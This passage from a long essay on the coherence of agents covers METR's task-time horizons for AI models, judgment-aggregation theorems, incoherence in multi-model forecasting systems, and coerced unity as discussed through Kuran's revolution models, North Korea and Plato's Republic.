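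One of the paper's authors agreed with part of the criticism, saying that the word "coherence" had caused much of the confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The study hadn't examined other meanings of the word, such as how few errors a model makes or whether its errors within a single attempt go together. The author also conceded that some of the writing overstated what the results imply, especially for superintelligence. The revised paper uses the term "error-incoherence". Hägele and colleagues describe its relationship with intelligence as inconsistent in their revised summary, and call the finding about long tasks their most robust.

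They also note that their method requires tasks with well-defined answers, which makes it hard to apply to most composite agents. For example, a company enters the Brazilian market once, not 30 times, and there is no known correct answer to compare its decision with.

### Relative and absolute coherence

Another participant in the same discussion thought the survey's raters had noticed something real, and proposed two terms to describe it. Relative coherence is how well an agent's parts work together, compared with what the same parts could achieve after small rearrangements. Absolute coherence is how much the agent can bring together.

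The participant's example was Google, which is far more capable than it was when it had fewer than ten employees, but probably less coherent in the relative sense. Ten people who share a room soon notice if two of them are doing the same job. In a very large company, two teams can build competing products for a year before anyone finds out. But the large company can combine engineers, lawyers and data centres in projects that ten people couldn't attempt. Similarly, the workshop has higher relative coherence than the firm (90 per cent against 40 per cent), but it brings together the work of only nine people, while the firm brings together the work of 400.

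Learning can have the same effect on a single mind. A student who memorises some theorems can solve textbook exercises without seeing how the theorems relate to the rest of mathematics. She is better at mathematics than before, but her knowledge is less integrated.

The distinction also helps explain why the survey's raters disagreed. As another commenter observed, the first two versions of the coherence question suggest an agent that wants one thing, and by that standard a thermostat is more coherent than Google. The third version, about self-undermining behaviour, concerns parts that work against each other. Someone with a dozen unrelated interests may do badly on the first two versions but well on the third, if those interests don't interfere with each other. Someone who makes the same resolution every January and drops it every February does badly on the third, however simple the resolution.

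An agent with low relative coherence can still defeat a better-organised rival if it is capable enough. The same commenter speculated, without offering evidence, that small gains in intelligence might often make up for large losses in coherence.

Sohl-Dickstein proposed a measure that could help to test it. The measure estimates the share of a scarce resource, such as money or staff time, that an organisation spends on activities with no direct link to its mission. He also suggested asking whether institutions that have survived for longer are more coherent than others of equal intelligence. His measure comes close to relative coherence, but someone must decide what counts as part of the mission. If supervision counts as useful work, the coerced firm and the willing firm could get the same score, but if it counts as waste, the coerced firm will probably do worse.

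### How long a task AI models can complete

The best-known measurements of AI progress concern absolute coherence and come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of a task by the time a human expert would need to complete it. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity.

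Each of METR's tasks has to be a single piece of work that cannot easily be divided. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. A typical long task is more like repairing a complex program, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. To finish such a task, a model has to direct many steps toward one result.

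By this measure, models have become much more coherent as they have become more capable. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. In January, METR (2026) had estimated a doubling time of about 131 days (4.3 months) for models released since 2023.

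The trend is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's earlier figures to allow for uncertainty about how long humans take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But if METR's estimates of human times were all too high or all too low by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3.

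Longer horizons are compatible with the finding that errors become more incoherent on long tasks. The horizon depends on how often a model fails, while error-incoherence depends on how much its failures vary. A model might fail at fewer day-long tasks even as its remaining failures become harder to predict.

METR's figures for an agent based on an older model, OpenAI's GPT-5, allow a rough comparison of the two measures. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, only a sixth of its error would be variance, and the rest would count as consistent. But a model that always fails a task may fail in a different way each time, and it may fail because the task is too hard rather than because it is pursuing some other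 goal.

Models do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes how METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgement. Models designed new tests of AI ability, but METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. A 27-hour horizon is therefore evidence that a model can work coherently on a long task when the goal is clear and success is easy to recognise.

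Time horizons give much less evidence about relative coherence. METR measures the length of a task by the time a human needs, not by the number of steps the model takes. A model that wasted half its steps would have the same horizon as one that wasted none, if both finished the same tasks.

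## How a group whose members disagree reaches consistent judgments

The theorems about money pumps and Dutch books start from an agent that already has preferences and beliefs. A board, a court or a political party has to form its preferences and beliefs from its members' views, usually by voting, and these may be incoherent even if every member is coherent.

Suppose the three directors of a firm rank its options as follows.

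| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | Canada | Brazil | Stay at home |
| Director 2 | Brazil | Stay at home | Canada |
| Director 3 | Stay at home | Canada | Brazil |

Directors 1 and 3 prefer Canada to Brazil, directors 1 and 2 prefer Brazil to staying at home, and directors 2 and 3 prefer staying at home to Canada. The board therefore has circular preferences, although none of its members does. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described such cycles in the eighteenth century. If the directors are willing to pay for what they prefer, a trader can use the board as a money pump, because each swap will win two of the three votes.

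Voting can also make a group's beliefs inconsistent. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breaking a contract. He is liable if and only if the contract forbade a certain action (*p*) and he did it (*q*).

| | Did the contract forbid it? (*p*) | Did he do it? (*q*) | Is he liable? (*p* and *q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
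| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's answers are consistent, but the majority's aren't, because a different pair of judges accepts each premise and only judge 1 accepts both. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager drew attention to such cases in 1986, and philosophers now call the general problem the discursive dilemma.

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, describe three employees who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different one of these points, so each point wins by two votes to one. But no employee belongs to all three majorities, so all three oppose the sacrifice.

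A group can also get into this position gradually. In another of their examples, a political party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When it has to decide in September whether to cut other spending, a majority may well vote no, leaving the party with three popular policies that it can't carry out together.

Majority voting produces consistent judgments as long as the questions are unconnected. List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, explains that it can produce inconsistent ones when the group judges three or more propositions that can't all be true together, but where the rest could be true if any one were dropped. "The contract forbade it", "he did it" and "he isn't liable" form such a set. "Canada is better than Brazil", "Brazil is better than home" and "home is better than Canada" form another, so Condorcet's cycle is a special case of the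 same problem.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other voting rule could do better. He considered rules that turn the members' rankings of three or more options into a single ranking for the group, and set four conditions:

- **Universal domain:** the rule works whatever rankings the members have.
- **Collective rationality:** the group's ranking is complete and transitive.
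- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** how the group ranks two options depends only on how its members rank those two.
- **The weak Pareto principle:** if every member prefers one option to another, so does the group.

Arrow proved that only a dictatorship meets all four conditions. In social choice theory, a dictatorship is a rule that makes the group's view the same as one fixed member's, whatever the others think.

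List and Pettit proved a similar theorem for judgments. They require the group's judgments to be complete (it accepts each proposition or its negation), consistent (it never accepts both) and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows from what it accepts). They also assume universal domain, anonymity and systematicity. Anonymity means it makes no difference which member holds which opinions. Systematicity means the group's view of a proposition depends only on what the members think of that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition. If the group has to judge *p*, *q*, "*p* and *q*" and the negation of "*p* and *q*", no rule meets all these requirements.

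The court's case proves this for three members. Two judges accept *p*, two accept *q*, and two accept "not both". By anonymity, only the number of supporters matters, and by systematicity, the same number must have the same effect for every proposition. So the court has to accept all three propositions or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "*p* and *q*", which implies *p*, but it has not accepted *p*.

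To extend the proof to any larger odd number, List and Pettit add members in pairs, one who accepts both *p* and *q* and one who rejects both, so the three propositions still have equal support. With an even number of members, they arrange a tie between "*p* and *q*" and its negation, so that the group must accept both or neither. The argument does not depend on the size of a majority, so it also applies to a rule that requires two-thirds support, and even to one that always follows the minority.

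Giving some members more weight than others doesn't help a group much, as Dietrich and List (2005) show in *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*. Their first theorem drops anonymity, which rules out both unequal weights and dictators, but keeps universal domain, collective rationality and systematicity. For propositions linked like the court's, the only rules left are dictatorships and "inverse dictatorships", under which the group always believes the opposite of what one member believes.

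Their second theorem replaces systematicity with two weaker conditions. Independence requires the group's view of each proposition to depend only on the members' views of that proposition, but the rule may differ between propositions. The unanimity principle requires the group to accept whatever all its members accept. If a chain of conditional inferences leads from any proposition to any other, only dictatorships satisfy these two conditions along with universal domain and collective rationality. Propositions about how three or more options rank are connected in this way, so Dietrich and List can derive Arrow's theorem (for rankings without ties) from their own.

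The court's propositions are not connected closely enough for the second theorem to apply, and a simple rule takes advantage of this. Under this rule, the court answers "no" to each question unless all three judges answer "yes". It then finds that the contract didn't forbid the action, that the defendant didn't do it and that he isn't liable, which is consistent. The rule never produces a contradiction, because all the judges accept "*p* and *q*" exactly when all of them accept *p* and all of them accept *q*. It violates systematicity, since a "yes" requires all three judges but a "no" requires only one.

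### Why a dictator always passes

A group with a dictator, such as a country where one citizen always decides how much to pollute, is consistent whenever the dictator is. List calls this solution "degenerate and unappealing", but Arrow's theorem shows that no other rule that meets his conditions guarantees consistency. So consistency alone doesn't show whether a group is well run or just follows one person's will.

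A dictator in this technical sense need not threaten anyone. If climbers agree to follow their guide on every question, the guide is their dictator, and they may be glad to have one.

The theorems allow a group to be consistent without a dictator. Its members may agree enough for majority voting to work. List and Pettit describe one pattern of opinion that guarantees this. Suppose an odd number of members can be lined up so that, on every question, everyone who says yes stands on one side of everyone who says no. The middle member is then always in the majority, so the group's judgments match that member's and are consistent if that member's are.

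An observer who compared this group's decisions with its members' opinions would find that the group always agreed with the same person, as it would under a dictatorship. Here too, the difference appears only when opinions change. If the middle member moved to the far left, the group would follow whoever was then in the middle, whereas a group ruled by a dictator would move to the far left with the dictator.

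Members may also appear to agree when they don't. A voting rule counts the answers they give, which may differ from what they believe. If a company's directors are too frightened to contradict its owner, the board can use a fully democratic rule and still adopt the owner's opinions every time.

### Ways out and their prices

A group that wants neither a dictator nor forced agreement has to relax one of the other conditions. The next table shows what happens when several rules are applied to the same three judges.

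| Rule | Did the contract forbid it? | Did he do it? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on every question | Yes | Yes | No |
| Vote on the premises, then infer the verdict | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vote on the verdict only | No view | No view | No |
| More than two-thirds needed for any answer | No view | No view | No view |
| "Yes" only if unanimous, otherwise "no" | No | No | No |
| Judge 2 decides everything | Yes | No | No |

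Only the first rule produces a contradiction. But the verdict depends on which of the other rules the court uses, even though no judge's opinion changes.

**Deciding the premises first.** Under the second rule in the table, the court treats the verdict differently from the premises, so it gives up systematicity. It may then have to overrule the majority on the question that matters most. For example, the employees would have to forgo their pay rise even though all three voted to keep it.

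Members may also disagree about which propositions are the premises. One employee may start from her views about the danger and the guard and work out what to do. Another may be so sure the sacrifice is wrong that she concludes one of the arguments for it must be mistaken. Whoever decides the order of the votes can also influence the result. The party, for example, would have ended up with a different programme if it had voted on spending cuts first.

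The rule also rewards dishonesty. Judge 3 thinks that the defendant did it but isn't liable. If he pretends to believe that the defendant didn't do it, that premise loses by two votes to one and the court reaches the verdict he wants. List reports that a rule is immune to this kind of manipulation if and only if it satisfies independence and monotonicity. Monotonicity means that extra support for a proposition never causes the group to reject it. A dictatorship satisfies both conditions. So if a group gives up independence to avoid a dictatorship, some members can sometimes get their way by lying.

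**Revising after a straw vote.** A group can vote provisionally on each new question and check the result against its earlier judgments. If they conflict, the members discuss which to give up. The party would notice in September that its three policies are inconsistent, and could then drop the tax cut, reduce the defence plans or accept the spending cuts. This is more flexible than fixing the premises in advance, because the members can reconsider any earlier decision. But it takes time, it still commits the group to something most members voted against, and it gives considerable influence to whoever proposes the revision.

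**Requiring a supermajority.** The group can require more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members to accept a proposition before the group does, where *k* is the size of the largest set of propositions that contradict one another only when taken all together. In the court's case *k* is 3, so the fraction must exceed two-thirds. Any three subsets that each contain more than two-thirds of the members have at least one member in common. If the group accepted all three propositions, that member would hold contradictory beliefs, which we have assumed nobody does.

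The drawback of a supermajority threshold is stalemate. With three judges, "more than two-thirds" means all of them, so the court can't answer any of its questions. The threshold rises as the questions become more entangled, and with a *k* of 10 it is over 90 per cent. List suggests that bodies with a strong culture of consensus, such as the UN Security Council, may tolerate stalemate. But if such a group also insists on accepting everything that follows from its judgments, and keeps conditions like those in the theorems, the only rules left are oligarchies, in which the group accepts exactly what a fixed set of members all accept.

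The group can adopt the closest compromise, which is the consistent set of judgments with the fewest total disagreements with its members. In the court's case, this produces a tie. If the court adopts any one judge's answers in full, it disagrees with each of the other two judges on two questions, or four in total. If it answers "no" to everything, it has five disagreements. So the court still needs a way to choose between its members.

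**Averaging degrees of belief.** The dilemma concerns yes-or-no answers. If the judges report probabilities instead, and each judge's report obeys the axioms of probability, then the average of their reports does too. Suppose all three judges are certain of their answers. The court then gives *p* and *q* a probability of two-thirds each and "*p* and *q*" a probability of one-third, which is coherent. But a court has to reach a verdict, and if it accepts whatever is more likely than not, it contradicts itself again by accepting *p* and *q* separately while rejecting "*p* and *q*".

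### Giving each part its own questions

Large organisations rarely put every question to every member. A company's lawyers judge whether a plan is legal, its engineers judge whether it is feasible, and the board combines their answers. This saves time and uses expertise, but it ignores what most members think about most questions. The court could do the same by letting judge 2 decide what the contract says and judge 3 decide what the defendant did. Both would answer "yes", and the court would find the defendant liable although neither judge thinks he is.

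That verdict is at least consistent, because the two premises are logically independent and the court infers the rest. When the specialists' questions overlap, their answers may be inconsistent, as in the firm whose sales and finance divisions each gave a probability of 60 per cent to opposite claims about a tariff. In *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, Kotawala (2026) studies this problem in AI systems that send different parts of a question to different language models.

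Kotawala measures a system's incoherence by the straight-line distance between its probabilities and the nearest coherent set. For the firm, the nearest coherent pair is 0.5 and 0.5, so the distance is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14. In one of Kotawala's cases, four specialists each estimated the chance that the largest stock-market launch by an American AI start-up in 2026 would come from a different sector. None of them knew that the four sectors covered every possibility. Their estimates added up to 2.50 instead of 1, which put them about 0.75 from the nearest coherent set.

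Kotawala also proves that when each question belongs to one component, coherent components guarantee a coherent system only if no logical constraint links the questions of different components.

To find out how common the problem is, Kotawala used four fairly small models, two from OpenAI and one each from Anthropic and Meta. The models answered sets of related questions about future events, and Kotawala adjusted each model's probabilities so that they were coherent within each set. A composite answer then took the probability for each question from a model chosen at random. Any incoherence in the composite had to come from the combination, since each model's own answers were coherent. Across 1,876 composites, the share that was incoherent depended on how the questions were related:

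| Relation between the questions | Incoherent composites |
|---|---|
| Exactly one of several outcomes will happen | 94% |
| One statement is the negation of the other | 66% |
| One statement is "*A* or *B*" | 43% |
| One statement is "*A* and *B*" | 33% |

When a single model answered every question in a set, the incoherence was zero. This arrangement corresponds to a dictatorship and passes the test for the same reason. Disagreement between the models caused only part of the incoherence. When four separate runs of one model replaced the four models, 22 to 60 per cent of the incoherence remained.

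More capable components helped only a little. Kotawala repeated the test on the first kind of question with a stronger panel that included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The average distance fell by 39 per cent, from 0.118 to 0.072, but 97.8 per cent of the composites were still incoherent.

Kotawala tried several remedies, some of which resemble ways a committee can avoid inconsistency. In one test, similar to a straw vote, each specialist saw the full list of outcomes, the rule that the probabilities must add up to 1, and the others' first estimates. On 20 especially incoherent sets, the average distance from coherence fell from 0.519 to 0.298. Sixteen sets improved and three got worse, but none became fully coherent. Giving the specialists web search results didn't help. An advanced reasoning model that could consult the specialists repeatedly before submitting an answer was coherent in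 all 200 trials, but it needed almost seven calls per question instead of one.

The remedy that needed the least computation was a short program that moves the system's probabilities to the nearest coherent ones, usually by subtracting the same amount from each outcome's probability when the total is too high. It takes about a millisecond and always works, as long as someone has told the program how the questions are related. The repaired forecasts were slightly more accurate on average, but they gave almost no advantage to simulated bettors who already corrected for the incoherence.

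Most of this evidence comes from a simulation that randomly assigned models to questions. In a smaller test, another model chose the specialists for 20 sets of questions and briefed them. The average distance was about half that under random assignment, but all 20 answers were still incoherent.

Kotawala warns that a coherent forecast can be confidently wrong, especially where the components disagreed most. A score of zero also does not show how a system became coherent. One model may have answered everything, the specialists may have reconciled their estimates, or a program may have overridden all their estimates.

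### Whether a group agent can have coerced members

List and Pettit think a group can't pursue purposes without consistency, because contradictory judgments give it no clear basis for action. The group therefore has to "collectivize reason", which means making sure that it is rational as a whole, even where this makes it less responsive to its members. They develop this view in their 2011 book *Group Agency*, where they argue that a group's view of a question can't always be the majority's. Two groups with identical members may also reach different conclusions if their procedures differ, as the court does under different rules. List and Pettit see this as a reason to treat such a group as an agent in its own right.

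Critics doubt that the discursive dilemma commits social science to group minds. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* describes a first empirical test of that claim. The test found no break between the attitudes of groups and those of their members, and the paper concludes that the theory of judgment aggregation bears on how to design institutions, not on what exists. Even if that is right, the theorems matter here because whether a composite agent works well is largely a question of design.

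List and Pettit's account allows a group's unity to be coerced. *Collective Wisdom*, which draws on it, says that a group needs an organisational structure for forming judgments, such as a voting procedure, a deliberation protocol "or any other mechanism". A military junta may have such a structure. Suppose five officers vote on the premises of each decision, announce consistent policies and imprison anyone who disobeys. No single officer is a dictator in the technical sense, and the regime as a whole reasons well.

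Pettit counts the members' acquiescence among his five elements of group agency, but the worker in his example, who takes a job to avoid starvation, meets that condition. List and Pettit point out that even a company's directors can face a shareholder revolt. The threat of revolt is a useful check on directors, but a group doesn't need such a check to count as an agent.

Other accounts are about how members treat each other. Troquard (2025), in *A Simple Logic of Cohesive Group Agency*, defines cohesion by whether subgroups successfully help one another to reach a goal, as when three people lift a piano. A gang can be cohesive in this sense, and so could a group of forced labourers, since the definition doesn't depend on why members help.

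In *Group Agency and Individualism*, the philosopher Carol Rovane (2014) accepts that group agents are real but criticises List and Pettit for continuing to treat individual human beings as the natural persons. She argues that rational unity, even in one human being, is "always a product of effort and will". On her account, thoughts and intentions belong to one agent because of a commitment to making them fit together. A human being who never tried to reconcile Monday's plans with Tuesday's might therefore not be a single agent, while several people who reasoned together from one shared point of view might be.

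This seems to leave less room for coerced unity. In the coerced firm, the owner is committed to making the firm's plans fit together, but the staff may be complying only to keep their jobs. If so, the agent on Rovane's account is the owner, perhaps with a few loyal managers, and the staff are more like instruments. The willing firm's staff, who argued until they had a strategy they could defend, are better candidates for parts of a larger agent.

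But effort and will can also come from fear. An accountant who is afraid of being fired may work late to reconcile the firm's budget with its strategy, reasoning carefully from the firm's point of view. Her commitment is real even though she would leave if she could. Rovane's account excludes people who merely comply, but it may include people who commit themselves because they see no alternative.

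## Consistency produced by coercion in states and in single minds

A frightened accountant's budget balances as well as a contented accountant's, and nobody could tell from the figures who wrote it. An owner who wants his whole firm to look just as consistent has to keep its disagreements out of its decisions, but he doesn't have to settle them.

The head of a firm can start suppressing disagreement by keeping people from expressing it. If he cancels the monthly staff meeting and reads everyone's messages, an engineer who doubts the export strategy never learns that most of the sales team doubt it too. Next he makes dissent riskier by firing the first person who objects. He may never have to fire a second, because everyone has now seen what happens. The disagreement then continues in private. A designer wants to speak up, but her husband begs her not to because they have a mortgage. One of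 her colleagues argues both sides with himself at three in the morning. An outsider who studies the firm's decisions will find one strategy and no sign of the disagreement or the coercion.

Ngo calls an agent well-founded to the extent that conflicts between its parts don't cause conflicts inside those parts. In a well-founded company, two executives can fight for power while everyone below them gets on with their jobs. In the coerced firm, a dispute between the owner and his staff has become a dispute inside a marriage and inside one man's head.

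### North Korea and the cost of control

Ngo gives North Korea as an example of a country that is very coherent but poorly founded. Its government follows one man's instructions and its people follow the government's, with no open dissent even in local communities. Ngo expects that dissent still exists within families and individuals. Some North Koreans may feel safe enough to disagree within their families, others may disagree only in their own thoughts, and a third group may hide their objections even from themselves. He sees the size and cost of the apparatus that represses this dissent as evidence that it exists. He thinks the country would lose its coherence if that apparatus ever broke.

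In 2014 a United Nations commission of inquiry estimated that North Korea held between 80,000 and 120,000 people in political prison camps, out of a population of about 25 million. It also found that the state punished offenders' relatives, sometimes across three generations. This gives a dissenter's parents and children a strong reason to silence him before any official learns of his dissent, so his conflict with the state becomes a conflict within his family.

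Heavy spending on control is good evidence of suppressed conflict, because a government has little reason to pay for camps and informers if everyone is content. Light spending is much weaker evidence of harmony, because an owner doesn't have to carry out a threat that everyone believes. Three years after firing one person, he may spend no more on discipline than an owner whose employees cooperate willingly. Ngo's suggestion about unconscious dissent is even harder to check, because someone who never has a disloyal thought may be suppressing it or may simply be loyal.

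### Why a hated government can look secure

In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) modeled how a whole population can hide its views. He calls it "preference falsification" when people publicly express a preference that differs from the one they would reveal in a secret ballot. Václav Havel, the Czech dissident who later became president, had described an example in 1978. A greengrocer puts a sign saying "Workers of the world, unite!" in his window. He doesn't care about the slogan and only wants to avoid trouble, but passers-by see one more loyal shop.

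In Kuran's model, people choose whether to side publicly with the government or the opposition based on reputation and integrity. Reputation matters because each camp rewards its supporters, and a bigger camp can reward them better. Integrity matters because people dislike pretending. Kuran made the same point about integrity in an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, adding that pretending bothers some people more than others. People ignore the benefit of living under a better government, because one person's choice is too small to bring it about.

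Let *x* measure how far someone privately favours the opposition, from 0 to 1, and let *S* be the share of the population that he or she expects to support it openly. Then:

Value of siding with the government = *f*(1 − *S*) + *N*(1 − *x*)

Value of siding with the opposition = *F*(*S*) + *N*(*x*)

Here *f* and *F* are the rewards that the two camps offer, and *N* is the satisfaction of being honest. Suppose, with invented figures, that each camp's reward is 10 times its share of the population and that *N* is 6 times its argument. A person then joins the opposition once *S* exceeds 0.8 − 0.6*x*. Someone who privately wants the government gone (*x* = 1) waits until 20 per cent of the population is protesting. Someone who is undecided waits for 50 per cent, and a sincere supporter of the government waits for 80 per cent. If every citizen privately wanted the government gone, none of them would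 protest, because each would be waiting for 20 per cent of the population to protest first.

Coercion works through *f*. If the government raises its multiplier from 10 to 14, the same citizens wait to protest until a third of the population is protesting. If the multiplier falls to 5, they will protest even if they expect to be alone, and the government loses all its public support in a day, even if nobody's private opinion changes.

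### Ten people and one small change

*Now out of Never*, Kuran's 1991 article on the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe, argues that people who hid their dislike of their governments misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of an uprising. His argument is easiest to follow with a society of ten people. Each person has a threshold, the percentage of the population that must already be protesting before they will join.

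Suppose ten people have protest thresholds of 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 per cent. The first person protests whatever the others do, which makes 10 per cent. Nobody else will join at less than 20, so the protest stops there. Now suppose a policeman insults the second person and her threshold drops to 10. She joins the first, which makes 20 per cent and brings in the third person. That makes 30 per cent, which brings in the fourth, and so on until everyone but the tenth person is protesting.

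The table adds two more societies for comparison.

| Thresholds (per cent) | Average threshold | People who protest |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 47 | 1 |
| 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 46 | 9 |
| 0, 10, 30, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 47 | 2 |
| 0, and nine people at 100 | 90 | 1 |

In the third society the policeman has insulted the second person too, but the third person is slightly more cautious, so the protest stops at two. The fourth society has one discontented person and nine contented ones. From outside it looks as united as the first, with one protester and nine loyal citizens. If an insult lowered the second person's threshold to 10 in either society, she would join the protest. In the first society this would set off a revolution, but in the fourth nobody would follow her.

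The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) had already made a similar point about riots in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*. Suppose each of 100 people has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. If the thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, everyone riots. If the person with a threshold of 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, only one person riots. A reporter would probably call the first crowd a mob and the second a group of respectable citizens with one troublemaker among them. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) describe an even more misleading pair, in which a group eager to act stays quiet because it has no instigator, while a less eager group mobilises completely.

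Kuran also proposed a measure of the instability that a calm surface can hide, which he called revolutionary potential. Take the share of the population that would join the opposition if it took off, and subtract the share that people would have to expect before it took off. (This is the formula for a country with no open opposition at the start.) He worked through several such cases:

| Open opposition now | Expected support needed to start a revolution | Support the opposition would reach | Revolutionary potential |
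|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | No level is enough | 0% | 0 |
| 0% | 50% | 80% | 0.3 |
| 0% | 20% | 100% | 0.8 |
| 0% | 15% | 100% | 0.85 |

An observer who counted protesters would score all four countries the same. In the last of them, a fifth of the population wants the government gone as strongly as anyone can, yet no one protests. In this model, discontent can prepare the way for a revolution but can't start one by itself. Kuran cites a study by Snyder and Tilly that found the level of collective violence in France between 1830 and 1960 was unrelated to the degree of mass discontent.

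His main historical evidence is that revolutions have surprised the people with the best information and the most to lose. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fled, the CIA judged his position very secure. In spring 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini promised in public that the monarchy would soon collapse but told his close associates that the Shah would probably survive. In December 1978, a month before the Shah fled, Khomeini's aides were still trying to find him a new place of exile for April, when his French visa would expire. In Russia, three days before the Tsar's overthrow in 1917, the British ambassador reported some disorders but "nothing serious".

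This evidence fits the model, but it would fit others too. People are also surprised by events that have nothing to do with hidden opinions, such as stock-market crashes. And because no one can see the thresholds, some set of them will match whatever happens. *The Logic of Revolutions*, a survey from 2019, accepts that hidden thresholds usually make revolutions impossible to foresee. Courtois, Nessah and Tazdaït (2024), in *Revolutions and rational choice*, review fifty years of attempts to explain why people join a revolution instead of leaving the danger to others, and find none of them entirely satisfactory. The ten-person example doesn't depend on the history, but it shows only that a group can be outwardly united without being at all stable.

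Kuran briefly mentions North Korea in his 1989 article. He cites the economist Gordon Tullock, who had observed that even a very badly run country can keep the same regime indefinitely if its ruling elite doesn't split. Tullock's examples were Albania and North Korea, which still looked alike in this respect in 1989. Albania's communists lost power in 1992, while North Korea's rulers have kept it.

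Given enough time, coerced unity may also become sincere. Kuran argued in a 1995 book that when parents keep their criticisms to themselves, their children grow up without hearing any. The children may then sincerely support the system because they can't picture an alternative. If so, a government that at first only silenced people eventually changes what they want, and removing its police might cause less trouble in the third generation than in the first.

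### Plato's oligarch and Plato's tyrant

The comparison between a repressive state and a repressed person is much older than these models. In the *Republic*, Plato likens the soul to a city and describes the kinds of people who correspond to bad constitutions. The oligarchic man, in Book VIII, saw his father lose everything and has put the love of money in charge of his soul. He lets his reason work only on how to get richer, and lets his spirit, the part that cares about honour, admire only wealth. He holds down his other appetites by force because he is afraid of losing his property, not because he has persuaded them that they are wrong or tamed them by argument.

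He behaves well in his ordinary business and has a good reputation. Plato suggests that his worse desires show when he becomes the guardian of an orphan and can steal without risk. This is the same kind of test as taking away the owner's power to dismiss people. Plato concludes that such a man is never free of civil war within himself and is in a sense two men. The better of the two usually wins, so he looks more respectable than most people.

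The tyrannical man of Book IX shows no such division. In Plato's account, a single passion, *eros*, has taken command of him, killed or driven out any desire that still felt shame, and made the rest serve it. He will rob his own parents to satisfy it. Plato ranks him last, even though he pursues one goal far more consistently than the oligarch does, because the tyrannical soul, taken as a whole, is the least able to do what it wants. Its best part is enslaved, and a small, mad part rules it. Plato reaches this verdict by asking what each part of the soul wants, which a record of the man's behaviour would not show.

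Plato also noticed how much a master's control can depend on outside help. He imagines a god moving a man who owns fifty slaves to a desert, with his family and slaves but no other free man to help him. At home he did not fear his slaves, because the whole city would have come to his aid. In the desert he is terrified that they will kill him, and he starts to flatter them and promise them their freedom. Neither he nor the slaves have changed, so a visitor could have watched them obey in the city for years without learning how they would behave in the desert.

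In *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant*, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard (2008) uses Plato to oppose what she calls the Combat Model of the soul, which she finds in David Hume. In that model, reason and passion are separate forces that fight for control, and the winner determines what the person does. A dieter eats the cake if her appetite beats her resolution, and otherwise she doesn't. Either way, it is hard to say what *she* did, since the outcome was only the result of a fight inside her.

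Korsgaard prefers a Constitutional Model, which she attributes to Plato and Kant. In this model, the parts of a person have different jobs, as the institutions of a state do. Appetite proposes an action, reason decides whether to do it, and spirit carries out the decision. An action belongs to the person, and not just to some force within her, when it comes from this whole arrangement. When the dieter refuses the cake, her reason rejects her appetite's proposal by a procedure that is part of who she is. Her appetite hasn't merely been overpowered by a stronger force, much as a citizen can lose a vote without being conquered.

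On this model, only a well-ordered soul is unified and only a unified soul can act, so a wicked person apparently can't act at all. Korsgaard can reply that unity comes in degrees and that Plato's bad constitutions hold together to some extent. This reply fits the oligarchic man, whose soul holds together until he is entrusted with an orphan's money. It doesn't fit the tyrannical man, because tyranny is also a kind of unity. His obsession governs everything he does, and he may waver less than a just man who listens to several considerations before deciding. Korsgaard therefore needs a reason other than consistency to call his soul badly constituted, and that reason has to concern how the passion rules the other parts. Someone who judges states by their coherence has the same problem with dictatorship, since it is the rule that always passes the formal test.

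### Whether self-control is suppression

Plato's oligarch raises a question that psychologists can investigate. People who stick to their diets, finish their essays and get to bed on time may be good at suppressing contrary desires, or they may have fewer of them.

For *Everyday Temptations* (2012), Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues had 205 adults in Germany carry a pager-like device for a week. When it went off, participants reported whether they felt a desire, how strong it was, whether it conflicted with their other goals, whether they had tried to resist it and whether they had acted on it. They reported 7,827 desires. Most were harmless, and people had some success in resisting the others. They acted on about 70 per cent of the desires they didn't try to resist and 17 per cent of those they did.

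Suppression appears to work when each desire is considered separately, though people may mostly have tried it where they expected to succeed. But when people were compared with each other, those who scored highly on a self-control questionnaire reported less conflict between their desires and their goals and also resisted their desires less, which makes them more like the willing firm than the coerced one.

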